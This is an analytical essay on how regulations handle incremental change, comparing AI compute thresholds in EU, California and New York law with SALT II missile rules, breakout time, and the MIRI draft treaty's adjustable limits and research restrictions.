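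A company can also take over a market by buying small rivals one after another. American rules add together purchases from the same seller but not from different sellers. In guidelines issued in 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they might judge a series of acquisitions together. That year the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, which had bought more than a dozen medical practices in Texas over about ten years. The full series gave the agency a stronger case than any single purchase would have, but by then it was trying to undo mergers instead of preventing them.

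### How AI laws add up compute

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. All three count compute from more than just the first training run.

| Law | Main threshold | Later training by the same developer | Changes by another company | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
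| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Counts | New duties above one-third of the original compute | Counts the computing used to generate training data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Counts | No separate threshold | No separate rule |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Counts | No separate threshold | Separate rule dropped in 2026 |

In the EU, once the original developer begins a large pre-training run, all its further work counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A company therefore can't present the stages of one project as several smaller models. The drawback is that its later versions never count as new models, however different they become.

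The European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. A common approximation of the second kind multiplies the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, so a modest amount of later training would take it over.

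California's law adds together the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls this cumulative compute. The law doesn't treat distillation separately, so a small model that learned from a very large one might stay well below the threshold.

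The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The governor had asked for changes, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that on 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version with the same thresholds as California's. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer includes the distillation rule.

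The amended text also leaves some doubt about models that pass from one company to another. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above 10²⁶, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) ties a developer's duties to the computing power it has itself used or intends to use. On a literal reading, neither company has used enough. The law treats a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, so it could cover two companies that planned the work together, but it might not cover unconnected companies that produced the same model.

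### When a modified missile is a new missile

A rule can also depend on how much a product has changed from an earlier version. SALT II let the United States and the Soviet Union modernise their existing land-based missiles but develop only one new type each. A missile counted as new if it differed from those its country had tested by 1 May 1979 in number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and related equipment that a missile can deliver.

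In February 1983 the Soviet Union tested a missile that NATO called the SS-25. The Soviet Union had already claimed another missile as its one new type, so it described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a design from the 1960s. American officials calculated that the throw-weight had risen by much more than 5 per cent. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had left part of the SS-13's payload out of their figure.

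The two governments had agreed on which baseline to use but not on its value, and the Soviet Union encrypted its test signals, which made the new missile harder to measure. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a probable violation in 1984 and a violation in 1985. In 1986, citing Soviet violations, it stopped observing the limits of the treaty, which the Senate had never ratified.

The START treaty of 1991 did more to settle the measurements. It listed the throw-weight of the SS-13 as 600 kilograms and that of the SS-25 as 1,000, which is 67 per cent more. It also restricted the encryption of test signals and let each side's inspectors examine the other's missiles.

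A moving baseline would have let the Soviet Union reach the same result without breaking the 5 per cent rule. If each version had been 5 per cent heavier than the last, the throw-weight after 11 changes would have been

600 × 1.05¹¹ ≈ 1,026 kilograms.

With the baseline fixed at 600 kilograms, the second change would already have exceeded the limit of 630.

### A third of the original compute

The EU has a similar rule for companies that modify other companies' AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would stay below it. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could use about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a provider, roughly 1,700 times the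 post-training limit in the MIRI draft.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For the model in the example, the first limit is 50 times lower than a third of the compute actually used. The rule avoids a dispute like the one over the SS-13 because it supplies a baseline when the real one is unknown.

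Even a fixed baseline is not enough for compute. Inspectors can compare a finished missile with the original, but developers use more compute with each modification. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute. If officials compare each modification separately with the original, none exceeds a third, although together they have used 90 per cent. The table shows the final total, as a multiple of the original, under different ways of applying a limit when every change is as large as the rule allows.

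| Changes in a row | 5% limit, measured from the previous version | One-third limit, measured from the previous total | One-third limit, each change measured from the original | One-third limit on all changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 4.21 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 9.99 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 1.71 | 23.7 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

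With a moving baseline, eight changes can multiply the total by almost ten. A fixed baseline slows this growth, but only a running total stops it. Keeping a running total would require each company to pass on a record of earlier companies' changes, which may be difficult for models that anyone can download. The total would also miss gains from better algorithms.

### Keeping a margin of time

A proposal published in September 2026 would apply to AI the idea of breakout time, on which the Iran deal was based. Governments would set limits so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning a system that could improve itself without human help or help someone attack people with a new virus. One year might be enough for governments to react, but the estimate could easily be wrong, so the proposal sets a longer period.

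Breakout time combines several kinds of small step in one figure. More chips, better algorithms and more capable permitted models all shorten it, so governments could respond to their combined effect even if no single change alarmed them. They could also balance one limit against another, for example by allowing more chips if the best permitted model were weaker.

Nobody can calculate the figure for AI with any confidence. For Iran, analysts could work from the amount of uranium and the power of the centrifuges, but AI has no equivalent formula. Progress may also accelerate as models do more of the research, so the last fifth of the path to a dangerous system could take less time than the fifth before it.

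The proposal's own estimates imply that governments might have to delete the best existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It estimates that fully automated AI research is only one to two years away at the current pace, so keeping those models may leave too little time. But it also estimates that openly released models are only six to eight months behind, and governments could not recall those. Deleting the closed models would therefore raise the breakout time from 12–24 months to perhaps 18–32, and limits on chips and research would have to provide the rest of the time needed.

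Companies would be destroying some of their most valuable products because of a disputed estimate, and their governments might suspect a rival of keeping a copy. The margin is also useful only if somebody acts while it lasts. Iran's breakout time, for example, fell from about a year to a few weeks before any government stopped the programme.

### Limits that officials can lower

A movable threshold is less drastic because it lets officials tighten a ban gradually as technology improves. In the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes the changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that members must register or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China,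 each with a veto.

One government can therefore restore a looser limit by refusing to approve a stricter one. The drafters could have chosen the opposite default, as the designers of snapback did, and kept the lower limit in force until the council voted to raise it. That would make the ban harder to erode, but it would also let a single official impose lasting restrictions on countries that objected.

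Officials would need to use this power often if algorithms kept improving. The table shows how far the MIRI limits would have to fall to keep the same effect if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year.

| Years after the start | Limit on training | Largest unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.3 H100 chips |
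| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 H100 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 0.2 of an H100 chip |

After three years, members would have to register single chips. After just over four, the ban would cover runs of 10²² FLOP, which require no approval under the original text. The drafters warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous if nothing interrupted this trend. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

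A government could therefore agree to stop a few huge training runs and later find that the treaty restricted its universities. Members outside the council might join its discussions if invited, but they could not vote. The United States and China could veto a lower limit, but each might still fear that doing so would look like admitting that it planned to cheat.

The Montreal Protocol balances flexibility with consent. A special majority, including two-thirds of the members voting, can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could let officials lower the training limit by up to a factor of ten and require ratification for anything further. If they lowered the limit threefold each year, they would need ratification after about two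 years.

### Restricting research

The MIRI drafters want to limit research partly so that governments don't have to keep lowering the thresholds. *Article VIII* of the earlier draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers five kinds of research:

- methods that make advanced models more capable or more efficient
- training spread over many sites or suited to consumer hardware
- forms of AI other than machine learning
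- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

The treaty's research division would classify each project as banned or controlled, and controlled projects could continue under monitoring. It could also propose new definitions and redraw the line between the two groups. Researchers therefore couldn't escape the rules just by inventing a technique the drafters hadn't named, a gap that lists usually leave open.

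Such broad wording could easily cover harmless work. Taken literally, the rule on efficiency includes a method that only cuts the electricity a chatbot uses. The rule on other forms of AI could reach a small university group working on logical reasoning. The later MIRI draft says restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and expresses hope that the limits can be kept narrow, though it says they may have to be fairly broad within AI. It also says its definition of AI needs refinement to clearly exclude programs like spellcheckers.

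Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge had mixed results. The American government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes from the 1950s, but in 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program that soon spread over the internet. A federal court ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and in 2000 the government removed most export restrictions on encryption. Nuclear secrecy worked better, partly because a person with a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium. AI falls somewhere between the two, since a published algorithm spreads as easily as an encryption program but training a large model still takes many chips.

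American courts have not settled how far the government may go in keeping technical information secret. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. *Article VIII* notes that the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

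### Watching the researchers

Inspectors can count chips, but they may have to question people to find out what they are researching. *Article IX* suggests interviews, auditors placed inside certain organisations, and monitoring of researchers' employment and whereabouts. The monitoring could include people who have moved from restricted research to related work. National agencies would penalise violations and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

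The intrusiveness of monitoring researchers depends on how many people it covers. *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large computing budget. The later draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to restricted research. Governments could monitor the smaller group without affecting most scientists, but a discovery by someone outside it might give officials a reason to monitor more people.

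Some opponents of an AI pause argue that a worldwide authority strong enough to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny, which they consider comparable to human extinction. The MIRI draft replies that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. It suggests limiting the authority's powers by defining them narrowly, sharing control among several governments and making the system transparent.

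That is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it. It is less convincing to people who doubt either point, since they would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent something they don't expect. The draft also starts by giving control to two governments. They might restrain each other when their interests differ, but other countries would have little protection if the two agreed.

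The same critics expect a pause to push research underground or into countries that stay outside the agreement. Wider definitions could make this worse by giving more researchers a reason to leave. The MIRI drafters answer that almost all countries would have to join and that members would pressure those that refused. So the success of the research rules depends on broad membership, which earlier bans often struggled to achieve.

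### Banning an outcome or a warning sign

In 2025, supporters of a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, disagreed about how to define what to forbid. Some defined the ban by its outcome, such as preventing any system that could cause human extinction. Critics with legal experience objected that companies' lawyers would exploit such vague wording, and that a regulator needed earlier signs it could check, such as training compute or specific abilities.

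Defenders of the outcome approach pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which ran from 1994 to 2004. It banned certain guns by name, as well as semi-automatic rifles with a detachable magazine and at least two of five features, such as a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed features and kept selling similar rifles. The defenders wanted governments to publish a list of forbidden activities and make clear that any new route to superintelligence was also forbidden.

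An outcome test alone would be very hard to enforce in time. If a ban covers only systems able to cause extinction, enforcers may not get conclusive evidence until somebody has built one. Warning signs come earlier, but they can be poor measures of the danger, and a developer who knows which signs are measured can work around them. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for automated research, which suggests that even the people building the technology find it hard to choose a good warning sign.

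A ban can combine a broad definition with a list of specific items, as export regimes do when they add a catch-all control to their list of goods. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, then bans specific earlier steps and lets officials add others. The definition provides the reason for banning a step, and inspectors enforce the narrower rules. Agreeing on each new step is still difficult, as members of the chemical weapons treaty found when they added Novichok to its lists.

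### Regulators can take slices too

Governments can extend a ban in small steps, much as developers can erode one. New York's RAISE Act began as a law on transparency and reporting. In late October 2026, before it had taken effect, two state legislators introduced a second version that would go much further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that under this version, a state office could limit the computing power used for model training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

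The bill uses running totals in several places. It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they had not released a product. These companies would report every quarter how much of their AI research was automated, and would report significant increases in risk within 72 hours. Regular figures would let officials follow a gradual trend without waiting for one alarming event, much as the IAEA's reports did with Iran's uranium. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' claims.

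Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that incidents over the past year had shown the need for stronger rules. The original act was meant as a first step. A company that accepted it as a modest reporting duty might now feel that the act's supporters had always wanted more. The MIRI draft also openly describes a staged plan, which starts with transparency measures and builds up to the full ban as political support grows.

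This is not salami-slicing in the usual sense, because the legislators announce their aims and need a majority for each law. New York's lawmakers also narrowed the act in March before proposing to expand it in October. The risk is greater when officials can widen a rule without a vote. Each change to a research definition might seem like a technical correction, and the people it affected might be too few to stop it, like the mine owners in Rákosi's Hungary. A legislature could guard against this by comparing the current rules with the original text every few years and voting on the total change.
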